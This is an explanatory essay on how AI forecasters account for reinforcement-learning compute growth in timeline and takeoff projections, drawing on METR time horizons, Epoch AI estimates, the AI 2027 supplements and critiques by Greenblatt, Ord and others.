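# How forecasters factor reinforcement learning compute into AI timeline and takeoff projections

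## Why reinforcement learning compute could grow so fast, and why that pace had to end

Forecasters of artificial intelligence usually measure what the best models could do at successive dates, work out what drove the improvement (mostly more computing power, or "compute", and better algorithms) and extend the trend. A timeline forecast predicts when AI will reach some level, such as doing all the programming at an AI company. A takeoff forecast covers the period after that, when AI automates AI research and so drives capabilities from roughly human level to far beyond it.

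Late in 2024, AI companies began to scale up reinforcement learning, a training stage that had used very little compute until then, and measured progress seems to have sped up at about the same time. Anyone extending the recent trend has to decide how much of it came from growing reinforcement learning from a low base. Compute for a small training stage can grow a thousandfold in a year, but once that stage takes up most of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total does.

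### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. Post-training covers all later training, including fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it based on whether the attempts succeed.

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an unusually full account of an RL stage in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on the reasoning model of that name. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3. For each question the model produced 16 answers, and simple rules scored them: a mathematical answer had to match the known solution, and a program had to pass a set of tests. The algorithm then compared each answer's reward *r* with the rewards of the whole group:

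$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training made answers with a positive *A* more likely and the others less likely. In 10,400 such steps, the score of R1-Zero, a version that went straight from pretraining to RL, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for high-school students. Its answers also grew much longer, although DeepSeek had given it no worked examples at this stage.

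Longer answers take more inference compute, which is the computing power a finished model uses when it answers. This is in addition to the compute used in training. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the September 2024 announcement of the reasoning model o1, reported that results improved with more RL and with more time spent reasoning on each question.

Researchers measure training runs in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and write 3e24 for a 3 followed by 24 zeros. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes 6 FLOP per token for each active parameter (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model). DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3e24 FLOP.

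### How METR measures progress

Most of these forecasts centre on a trend from METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), Kwa, West and colleagues proposed measuring models by the length of the tasks they can complete, defined as the time a skilled human needs.

They assembled about 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or so (picking out which of four files probably holds a password), and the longest take many hours. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted most of them, over 800 attempts in all, and the geometric mean of the successful times became the task's length. For 21 tasks without a usable human time the researchers estimated one. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers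 fitted a logistic curve to its record:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *β* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *σ* is the S-shaped logistic function, which equals one half when its input is zero. The input is zero when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the fitted curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes.

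Time horizons are easy to misread because they are given in hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, and that a model usually takes much less than two hours to do it. The two hours are how long the task would take a human who is closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project. The tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

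Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025 (212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days). Fitting only the 2024 models gave a faster doubling time of 104 days, but the 2024–2025 period included only six models, and the difference was hard to tell from noise. METR raised its growth estimate in 2026, according to *METR Time Horizons*. On the long trend, models would reach a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. The 2024–2025 trend gave earlier dates, with half the probability falling in 2027 and early 2028.

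In section 7.2.2 of its paper, METR suggested that time horizons grew faster in 2024 and 2025 because researchers had been using RL on task outcomes to make models better at taking long sequences of actions. METR called this agency training and thought it could lead to either faster or slower growth. The fast pace could last or increase if post-training uses compute more efficiently than pretraining to lengthen horizons. Growth could instead slow if the gains of 2024 and 2025 were a one-time boost from easy improvements that later ran out. On balance, METR expected agency training to raise the growth rate above that of 2019 to 2024. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), written for the AI 2027 scenario, built on METR's trend and cited this passage as a possible reason for the speed-up.

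The authors were less hopeful about compute. Training compute for the leading models had grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2 in 2019, and they doubted that either training or inference compute could grow by many more orders of magnitude (factors of ten) within five years. They expected this to slow horizon growth somewhat, with better algorithms partly offsetting the slowdown. They did not estimate how much further RL compute in particular could grow.

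### The catch-up argument

Josh You addressed that question in May 2025, in an analysis for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development. The answer depends on how fast RL compute was growing, how much was already being used, and how much total compute the largest training runs used. Companies had published very little of this, so the figures below are all estimates. They cover models from late 2024 and early 2025, not later runs.

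The growth rate comes from one comparison, between OpenAI's o1 and o3. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, and a graph at the launch showed o3 with ten times o1's training compute. The presenters did not explain the axis. Josh You took it to mean RL compute alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the graph had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute but already scored around 25% on AIME, which would be very unlikely if that were all the training it had ever had. OpenAI's description in *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* fits this reading: the company said it had retraced the scaling path in RL and added an order of magnitude of training compute. The tenfold increase is therefore fairly solid, but the pace is less certain because it comes from one pair of models at one company, and the time between their releases may not match the time between their training runs.

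OpenAI had given no figure for the level of RL compute, so the analysis used an estimate for DeepSeek-R1, whose benchmark scores were close to o1's. Ege Erdil had derived that estimate in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. About 8,000 training steps, each with 1,024 questions and 64 answers per question, at an average of 4,000 tokens per answer, come to roughly 2 trillion tokens. At 8 FLOP per token for each of 37 billion active parameters, that makes 6e23 FLOP, which is about 20% of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3 and would cost about a million dollars. DeepSeek had not published the number of questions and answers per step, so Erdil took them from an earlier DeepSeek paper and named them as the biggest uncertainty in the estimate.

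They turned out to be far too high. DeepSeek later disclosed in *DeepSeek-R1* that each step used 512 answers, not the 65,536 Erdil had assumed, and that the whole process took 147,000 chip-hours, worth $294,000. That is about 5.5% of the chip-hours used to pretrain V3. If the chips had run as efficiently as they did in pretraining, the RL stage would have taken at most 1.7e23 FLOP. They probably ran much less efficiently, because Erdil's formula gives only about 6e21 FLOP for R1-Zero when applied to the disclosed numbers of steps and answers with the same average answer length, though longer answers would raise this estimate. A starting point of 1e23 is therefore easier to defend than 6e23, and the true figure for R1 may be lower still.

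It is unclear how much of this applies to o1. Josh You thought o1 was probably the larger model, so its RL would take more compute, but he could not say which company trained more efficiently. Figures for two other reasoning models were little help. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used around 1e23 FLOP of RL and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used under 1e20, but both had first trained on reasoning examples written by other models, so their own RL could be small.

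In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likewise wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that every company was still spending little on the RL stage, and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million brought huge gains. He added that companies were working to raise this to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars, and that the field was at a "crossover point" where a new method was early on its scaling curve and could improve quickly. It is unclear whether the two smaller figures described real models or were just an illustration, and Amodei had direct knowledge only of Anthropic's spending. Still, if he was right, RL used well under 1e26 FLOP, which is on the order of what hundreds of millions of dollars buys by Epoch AI's conversion.

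Epoch AI estimated that the biggest runs used more than 1e26 FLOP in total, growing about fourfold a year. Because 1e26 is a lower bound, the real gap could have been wider.

### How long the gap could last

Take RL compute at 6e23 and let it grow tenfold every four months, which is a thousandfold, or 3 orders of magnitude, a year. The largest runs start at 1e26 and grow fourfold, or 0.6 orders of magnitude, a year. The gap at the start is 2.2 orders of magnitude and it closes at 2.4 a year:

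$$\frac{\log_{10}(10^{26} / 6\times10^{23})}{3 - 0.6} \approx \frac{2.2}{2.4} \approx 0.93\ \text{years}$$

RL compute catches up with total compute after about eleven months, when both are near 3.6e26 FLOP. Because RL compute is part of that total, it can then grow no faster than the total does, so its growth falls from a thousandfold a year to fourfold. A tenfold increase then takes twenty months instead of four.

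The same sum with other inputs gives the following waits, in months:

| RL compute at the start | Tenfold every 3 months | Tenfold every 4 months | Tenfold every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6e23 FLOP (Erdil's estimate) | 8 | 11 | 15 |
| 1e23 FLOP | 11 | 15 | 20 |
| 6e21 FLOP (from the disclosed answer counts) | 15 | 21 | 28 |

The date when RL compute catches up depends little on the estimated starting level. At the four-month pace, each extra factor of ten in the gap adds only five months, so if R1's compute was overestimated a hundredfold, the date would still come less than a year later. The same holds if the largest runs were several times bigger than 1e26. Josh You, who allowed for tenfold growth every three to five months from a level near R1's, expected RL to catch up by 2026 and its growth to slow "perhaps within a year".

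The result is much more sensitive to the pace. If companies had scaled RL by only tenfold a year, closing the gap from 6e23 would have taken over five years, and growth would then have slowed only from tenfold to fourfold a year. The arithmetic therefore shows that thousandfold annual growth could not last long, but not that companies would sustain it until they closed the gap. The abrupt slowdown is also a simplification, because pretraining needs some of the same budget and RL growth would probably ease off before the gap closed.

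### From compute to capability

Slower growth in RL compute would slow progress only if compute was driving that progress, and there is some evidence that it was. OpenAI's graphs for o1 and o3, and DeepSeek's for R1, show accuracy rising by roughly equal amounts each time training compute is multiplied by the same factor. If that pattern holds, an improvement that came every four months would come every twenty after the catch-up, and several forecasters went on to predict a slowdown for this reason. But the graphs cover mathematics and coding, and Josh You, who knew of no rigorous study of how RL scales, wrote only that progress in reasoning models "may slow down" as well.

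It also listed ways RL might stall before compute ran out. Training needs difficult problems with checkable answers, and developers may struggle to find, write or generate enough varied ones. Skills that models gain from mathematics and code may transfer poorly to fuzzier work. Research could also add to the cost. If a company has to run many parallel experiments to learn which problems and reward schemes work, the final training run is only part of the total cost. If that overhead persists, there would be less room to scale than the headline figures imply.

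On the other hand, reasoning models could keep improving quickly after compute growth slows if better data or algorithms have driven most of the gains so far. Epoch AI found some support for this later in 2025. It estimated that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining to match o1 on science and mathematics benchmarks, although o1 had probably used less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o. A similar comparison of two Claude models also gave a central estimate of about tenfold, within a range of 1 to 100, and attributed about half of the gain to the training and half to longer reasoning at inference. There was almost no gain on creative writing or on guessing where a photograph was taken.

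This suggests that the first jump to reasoning models came from a new method that needed little compute. The improvement from o1 to o3 is harder to attribute to method alone, because OpenAI used ten times as much compute for o3, and nobody outside the company could tell how much of the improvement came from the extra compute.

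## How AI 2027 and its successor model count reinforcement learning

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading AI company, a fictional firm called OpenBrain, builds a superhuman coder in March 2027. By the end of that year it has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every cognitive task. Several supplements set out the numbers behind the story.

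RL was part of the reasoning from the start. In the podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland recalled why Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, already expected such AI around 2027 when the team began writing in 2024. Kokotajlo thought that models were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies had not scaled up training on those tasks very much. He thought a few more orders of magnitude of that training might be enough. The published forecasts do not quantify this argument. RL affects them through the doubling time of METR's time horizon, and it also appears in a separate table of how a leading company would divide its compute.

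### The doubling time

Lifland and Jurkovic count an AI system as a superhuman coder if an AI company can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. In the simpler of their two methods, they start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, estimate the horizon a superhuman coder would need, and calculate how long the doublings in between would take.

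Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. This was a compromise between METR's long-term trend of seven months, its recent trend of 3.5 months, and the 2.5 months seen since late 2023 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. They considered the longer trends more robust but saw that the recent ones were faster. If RL growth caused the recent speed-up, the 4.5-month estimate already includes part of its effect, and the model carries that forward as a long-term trend.

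Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that growth in time horizons would be superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. One reason was that, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. The other was the speed-up, which agency training may have caused. They also gave a 10% chance that doublings would get slower, perhaps because each longer horizon requires a lot of training on tasks of that length.

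It is easy to work out how much these choices matter. Jurkovic's median requirement was a horizon of 1.5 working months, or about 250 hours, which is a thousand times 15 minutes and so ten doublings away. Lifland's was ten working years, or a little over 16 doublings. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes 10% less, *n* doublings take

$$T = d\,\frac{1 - 0.9^{\,n}}{0.1}$$

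This gives the following waits, in months:

| First doubling | Jurkovic, constant pace | Jurkovic, each 10% shorter | Lifland, constant pace | Lifland, each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 35 | 23 | 57 | 29 |
| 4.5 months | 45 | 29 | 73 | 37 |
| 7 months | 70 | 46 | 114 | 57 |

With March 2025 as the starting point, AI systems would meet Jurkovic's requirement in August 2027 if the doubling time starts at 4.5 months and shortens, or in December 2028 if it stays at 4.5 months. On METR's long-run trend, with no acceleration, they would meet it in January 2031. A forecaster who thinks the RL-era pace is temporary has reason to reject the faster doubling time and part of the case for acceleration. Removing both the faster doubling time and the acceleration delays the date by almost three and a half years.

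The formula also limits the total time for all remaining doublings, however many there are, to ten times the length of the first. A horizon whose first doubling takes 4.5 months therefore becomes infinite after 45 months. This is why Lifland's much higher requirement adds 28 months if every doubling takes the same time, but only eight if doublings get shorter.

Lifland put more weight on the other method, which starts from the date when AI masters RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds time for further abilities, such as handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback. One of these abilities is a longer time horizon. The estimate for it uses the same doubling time, so the RL-era pace also affects this method, but less, because it is only one of several estimates. The method allows for slower compute growth, but only from 2029 and only for compute as a whole. In Josh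 You's catch-up argument, growth in RL compute slows around 2026.

### The compute table

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected how the leading company would use its chips. The table has a row for post-training, which Dean described as RL-based with a focus on reasoning and agency. The last two rows below come from multiplying the shares through, and the 2027 column is the sum of Dean's four quarterly figures.

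| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's total compute (FLOP) | 2.5e27 | 1e28 | 4e28 | 1.15e29 |
| Share for training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20–30% |
| Post-training's share of training | 40% | 50% | 60% | 90–95% |
| Post-training compute (FLOP) | 4e26 | 2e27 | 1e28 | 2.5e28 |
| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | 6e26 | 2e27 | 6e27 | 2e27 |

Post-training compute grows about fivefold a year until 2026 and about 2.5-fold a year after that. Most of the fivefold growth comes from the company's total budget quadrupling each year. The table shows no increase like the tenfold one between o1 and o3, and there is little room for one because post-training already takes 40% of training compute in 2024.

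That starting level is hundreds to thousands of times higher than the estimates of 1e23 to 6e23 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1. Much of the gap could arise because Dean's figures are totals for everything a company trains in a year, while the R1 estimates cover the RL stage of one model. A company could use a lot of compute on trial runs while the RL behind each released model was still small and growing fast, so the table does not rule out a catch-up period. The table is also rough. Dean described the 2024 figure as 100,000 H100 chips working on RL for two and a half months, which comes to about 1.3e26 FLOP at the 20% utilisation assumed for post-training, a third of what the table implies. The supplement calls this part "a best guess not an informed forecast".

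The table's post-training row also leaves out some of the compute that post-training would use. Dean assigned another 20% of the company's compute to generating synthetic data, much of it for post-training.

None of this changes the forecast date for the superhuman coder, because Lifland and Jurkovic's calculation has no input for post-training's share of compute. Lifland told AXRP that the team could adjust the compute numbers after writing the scenario without changing much else. A reader who disagrees with Dean about RL would have to change the doubling time by hand.

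### Takeoff with a fixed amount of training compute

In 2027 Dean's company starts no large pretraining runs. It keeps post-training the big model from 2026, which reaches about 2e28 FLOP by March 2027, and the model's two successors each add about 1e28 FLOP. RL therefore continues throughout the takeoff, but with a roughly constant amount of compute.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that automated research would speed up progress after the superhuman coder, with no increase in training compute. For each later milestone, they estimated how long human researchers would need to reach it without AI help, and how many times faster the research would go with the AI available by then. People would need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to an AI that matches the best human researchers. With AI speeding up research fivefold at the start and 25-fold at the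 end, this step would take about four months. The next two steps would take people 19 and 95 years, but by the end AI would speed up research 2,000-fold. The median for the whole takeoff is about a year, but the ranges are very wide. For the last step without AI, the 80% interval runs from 2.4 to a million years.

Dean's table shows the same priorities. Research experiments rise from 6% of the company's compute in 2026 to 35% at the end of 2027, almost twice the share for post-training.

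RL does matter to the first step. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought it 55% likely that the first superhuman coder would fall short as a researcher because its training environments (the simulated tasks on which RL runs) had not taught the right skills. If better environments needed no more compute than the old ones, human engineers would take about two years to build them and train on them. If they needed much more, it would take about five years, because training compute is held fixed and more efficient algorithms would have to make up the difference. They gave a 30% chance to a deeper scientific obstacle, such as an RL algorithm that needs too much data or works only when answers are easy to check, and a 15% chance to the coder already being good enough. An RL compute shortage therefore adds about three years of human work, which AI working 5 to 25 times as fast would cut to between six weeks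 and seven months.

Continuous RL also lets a company apply a better algorithm or a new set of environments to an existing model without first spending months on pretraining. Kokotajlo and Lifland noted that the company in the scenario generally does not retrain from scratch once it has a superhuman coder. This assumption affects takeoff speed. When the AI Futures Project later updated its model to include the training needed to apply software improvements, very fast takeoffs became less likely.

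### A single measure of compute

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the timelines and takeoff supplements in December 2025. Its main coding milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at coding that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose the AI. This standard is easier to meet than the superhuman coder, which must also be 30 times as fast and as numerous as the engineers.

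The model measures progress in effective compute, *E*, which is training compute *C* multiplied by software efficiency *S*:

$$E(t) = C(t)\times S(t)$$

Software efficiency covers everything that lets a company get more capability from the same number of operations. It grows with research effort, which depends on coding labour, compute for experiments and research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments). Each gain takes more effort than the last.

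In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the same announcement on another site, one of the developers explained that the model uses the time horizon only to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require. The model first converts METR's trend from horizon by release date into horizon by effective compute, then extends the new curve to the horizon an Automated Coder would need. How soon the company reaches that level of effective compute depends on how fast *C* and *S* grow.

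Lifland gave a good reason for this design on the podcast: spending on chips and researchers cannot keep growing at its recent pace, and a forecast that extends the horizon by calendar date would miss the slowdown. The design lets the model represent slower growth in training compute, but the model has no separate term for RL, so it cannot represent a slowdown in RL compute while the total keeps growing.

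A simplified example shows what this can hide. Suppose each order of magnitude of pretraining compute adds *a* doublings to the time horizon, and each order of magnitude of RL compute adds *b*. During the catch-up, pretraining grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year and RL by 3. Afterwards both grow by 0.6:

$$\text{during: } 0.6a + 3b \qquad\qquad \text{after: } 0.6a + 0.6b$$

Total compute grows by about 0.6 orders of magnitude in both periods. A forecaster who tracks only the total would measure *a* + 5*b* doublings per order of magnitude during the catch-up and project that forward, but the later years deliver only *a* + *b*. If *a* and *b* are equal, the forecast is three times too fast. In the actual model, some of the extra gain could be counted as software efficiency, but the error would remain, because the forecaster would then project gains from more RL as if they were algorithmic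 progress.

The error can also be an underestimate. If RL adds more capability per operation than pretraining does, a company can improve its AI models by moving compute from pretraining to RL without increasing the total. A forecasting model with only one kind of compute would include this improvement under better software, but would leave out any further gains from continuing the shift.

The model also implicitly assumes that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms, as the AI Futures Project acknowledged. For RL, data largely means tasks and environments, so the model would not capture a shortage of good ones, which Josh You thought possible. Lifland guessed that modelling data separately would lengthen timelines a little. This was one reason his overall median was mid-2032 rather than the model's late 2030.

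Kokotajlo also considered RL outside the model's equations. He leaned towards the catch-up argument as the explanation for the speed-up since 2024, so he expected growth to return towards its long-run average. The same commentary includes two runs of the model with his own settings. With exponential growth, the Automated Coder arrives in 2034, five years later than with superexponential growth. If the horizon keeps doubling about every four months, as it has in the RL era, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030 even with exponential growth.

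### How much depends on superexponential growth

A physicist who writes as titotal had attacked this assumption in June 2025, in a long critique of the original timelines model. titotal argued that AI 2027 gave superexponential growth far more weight than its evidence could support. Many different curves fit the same few data points and give very different dates, and the model's own curves matched past time horizons poorly. titotal also found a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the bug shifted their median by about nine months.

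The AI 2027 team paid titotal $500 and conceded that their thinking on superexponential growth had been underdeveloped, but concluded that they should have given it more weight. They argued that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, and that a trend can only reach infinity with finite effective compute if it is superexponential. They also argued that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can do a thousand-year task already has most of what it needs for a two-thousand-year one, whereas going from one minute to two takes a lot of new specialised knowledge.

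These arguments make it plausible that the curve bends upwards at some point, but they are much weaker evidence that it does so before 2030, as the early dates require. The April 2025 supplement doubted the first argument, because METR grades models on whether they succeed, not on whether they beat people, and success rates may always fall as tasks get longer. Lifland now puts the probability of superexponential growth at about 90%, but told AXRP that its shape is very hard to set. The original 10% shortening was a crude choice that "seems roughly reasonable", and the newer values come mainly from Lifland's judgement of how hard various jumps in task length are, with some weight on fitting past data.

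The dates are very sensitive to that judgement. When a developer set each doubling to need 99% as much progress as the last, making growth almost exponential, the model's date for the Automated Coder was January 2040. A reader who turned the acceleration off entirely got 2042. With Lifland's median settings, the model reaches even the harder superhuman coder milestone in December 2031.

But the 2042 figure probably overstates how late an exponential trend would put the milestone. Lifland's default settings require a time horizon of about 125 working years, which makes more sense if the last doublings go by very quickly. Another reader, also a physicist, objected to infinite horizons and suggested that an AI with a one-month horizon at 80% reliability might already count as a superhuman coder. Kokotajlo, replying for the AI Futures Project, said that an exponential trend with a lower requirement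 was reasonable and that the model allows it. Lowering the requirement to one month removes between ten and eleven doublings. This brings the milestone forward by three and a half years if every doubling takes four months, or by about six years if every doubling takes seven.

### Why coding automation moved back

With Lifland's median settings, the old time-horizon model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was superexponential and in September 2028 if it was exponential. Compared with December 2031 in the new one, that is a delay of about three to five years. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year version as follows:

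- About two years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated.
- Slower projected growth in compute and research staff added about one year.
- Another year came from counting compute for experiments, where the old model had counted only labour.
- Updated parameters, mostly for the time-horizon trend, added the last year. Over half of this was because 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the old settings predicted.

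None of these changes separates RL from other training. The largest one corrects a mistake about diminishing returns. As the easy improvements run out, the same research productivity produces slower software progress. The old model instead assumed that if AI made researchers twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast for as long as they stayed that productive. Lifland had already corrected for much of this in May 2025, which moved the median of the time-horizon method back by 13 months.

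The original assumption had a large effect. Lifland's figure for a constant 4.5-month doubling time is 73 months. Adding the four months the supplement allowed for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracting about one for the lead of companies' internal models over public ones, gives mid-2031. The old model gave September 2028 for the same case, so AI speeding up research brought the forecast forward by nearly three years. That is a larger effect than shortening the doubling time from 4.5 months to the 3.5 months measured since 2024.

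## The dispute over whether the 2024–2025 speed-up would last

If the RL scale-up caused the faster growth in time horizons since 2024, the speed-up should end when RL compute catches up with the compute used in the rest of training. Models would keep their gains, and METR's older trend of time horizons doubling every seven months would continue from a higher starting point.

### What a temporary speed-up is worth

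Suppose the time horizon doubles every *d* months during a fast period of *T* months, and every *D* months before and after it. Compared with a trend that never sped up, every later milestone arrives earlier by

$$T\left(\frac{D}{d}-1\right)$$

One estimate from September 2025 put this gain at less than a year. That fits the doubling times that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had just given in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He put them at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically. With these numbers, the formula gives a gain of less than two months for 2024 and a little over four months for the first eight months of 2025, or about half a year in total.

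A slowdown in total compute would add to this. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) calculated that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026. Computation per dollar grows only about 1.4-fold a year, so most of the growth came from higher spending. At that pace, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov doubted that anyone would pay $770 billion unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Once spending levels off, compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years.

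Replies to Nesov's post disputed the size and timing of the slowdown more than whether it would happen. One commenter based their estimate on chip production instead of spending and expected growth of about 1.56-fold a year. Another pointed out that companies take time to make full use of the compute they already have, so if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress might not look much slower until 2031 or 2032.

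### Greenblatt's update

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought a large RL scale-up might bring very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by the time GPT-5 came out in August. That did not happen, even though companies had greatly increased RL and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Greenblatt therefore lowered the probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%. The probability for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%, because a year of progress at or above the trend also made it less likely that the trend was about to flatten.

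The 2029 figure depends on several steps. Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would complete one-month tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, which would require the length of tasks AI can complete to double every 96 days. Fully automating research engineering would then probably take about two more years, even with AI helping, and automating the rest of AI research perhaps another three to 18 months. One reader objected that Greenblatt was reading too much into a single release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible.

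Greenblatt recognized that the 2025 data could reflect a single jump at o3 followed by progress at roughly the historical pace, but forecast a doubling time of 170 days for the next two years, between the fast and slow trends. At that rate, AI would be able to complete one-month tasks at 80% reliability in four years, which implies between eight and nine doublings. Those doublings would take five years at 210 days each, or two and a half years at 3.5 months each.

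Some people still expected a jump, because RL so far had used poor training environments and companies would soon have good ones. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), also by Greenblatt, replied that better environments had probably already driven much of the progress since late 2024. A steady trend is the sum of many such advances, and companies keep shifting effort to whatever yields the most progress. The same reasoning is also a fair objection to the view that the speed-up was a one-time gain, since companies can put more into environments when RL compute gets expensive. Greenblatt estimated that a leading company could reasonably spend a billion dollars on them, enough for a million environments at $1,000 each. But this only makes a smooth continuation the default expectation, and Greenblatt acknowledged that advances could run out.

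### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

In October 2025 Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that growth in RL compute had to slow and that adding RL compute improved performance very little. He starts with two graphs from OpenAI's announcement of o1, which plot accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition against RL compute and against inference compute. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover a factor of 100. Across that range, more inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% by RL alone would take 10,000 times more compute.

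OpenAI's graph for o3 shows a similar slope, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude. On another OpenAI chart, o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score. This also fits the rule that ten times as much RL should be worth about three times as much inference.

Ord thought scaling RL had still been worthwhile because it started from so little compute. If o1's RL added 1% to the compute used in pretraining, ten times as much for o3 added only 10%. But xAI's launch chart for Grok 4, in July 2025, suggested that RL compute had grown to match pretraining compute, and Ord expected OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to reach that point soon. Another tenfold increase in RL would then multiply total training compute by 5.5, and each further tenfold increase would multiply it by almost ten. Ord thought one more tenfold increase might bring another jump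 in reasoning but would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". The November version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allowed for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more RL.

The consequences for timelines are large. While RL compute grows a thousandfold a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes 16 months. At the fourfold rate that follows the catch-up it takes

$$\frac{\log 10{,}000}{\log 4}\approx 6.6\ \text{years}$$

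and at Nesov's 1.4-fold rate it takes 27 years.

Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the evidence was weak because it came from a few points on graphs with no numbers on the compute axis. Ord's November version partly answers this by including a copy of the o1 graphs with relative compute marked, which confirms the factor of 100. Epoch AI's other objection, that the slope depends on the training method, is harder to answer. In one study of RL scaling, a newer method improved more than twice as fast with compute as GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. That study used much less compute than o1 or o3, but OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the total cost, and has probably improved it since.

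If the slope has doubled, the same gain requires 100 times more RL compute instead of 10,000 times more, which would take 3.3 years if compute grew fourfold a year. Ord's figure reasonably describes how OpenAI's models improved at competition mathematics up to early 2025, but it is weak evidence about RL in 2026 or about agentic work.

### RL compared with pretraining

Ord also tried to compare RL with the pretraining that had driven earlier progress. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Two older studies had found that matching the gain from 100 times more training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. Since RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, matching one GPT step would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. If RL compute grew fourfold a year, that would take ten years.

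As a possible explanation, Ord pointed out that RL learns very little from each operation. In pretraining a model gets feedback on every token, but in RL it may get one verdict on an answer thousands of tokens long, which Ord put at less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP. One reader objected that this does not explain a shallow slope. If RL needs *k* times as much compute as pretraining for the same result, then

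$$a+b\log\frac{C}{k}=(a-b\log k)+b\log C$$

so the curve moves to the right but rises just as steeply. To flatten it, RL would have to become less efficient as training goes on.

Answers get longer during RL training, which may reduce the slope. In DeepSeek-R1's training, the average answer grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so total compute grew roughly with the square of that number. A hundred times more compute then allowed only ten times more steps, which would halve the slope. Ord accepted that low information alone could not explain the result, and thought longer answers might account for part of it. The same reader guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pretraining, while Ord's figures imply three times as many. Under the reader's guess, a GPT-sized jump would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute, or 5 to 6.6 years if compute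 grew fourfold each year.

### What longer reasoning can reach, and what it costs

If RL and pretraining both become too expensive to scale quickly, companies can still let models reason for longer. Ord had found earlier that most of the initial gain from RL came from this longer reasoning. When Anthropic turned a base model into the reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, RL helped a little at the same answer length, but the larger gain came from answers about 30 times longer. Companies pay for training once but pay for inference every time the model is used, so Ord expected compute to drive AI progress less than before, which lengthens timelines.

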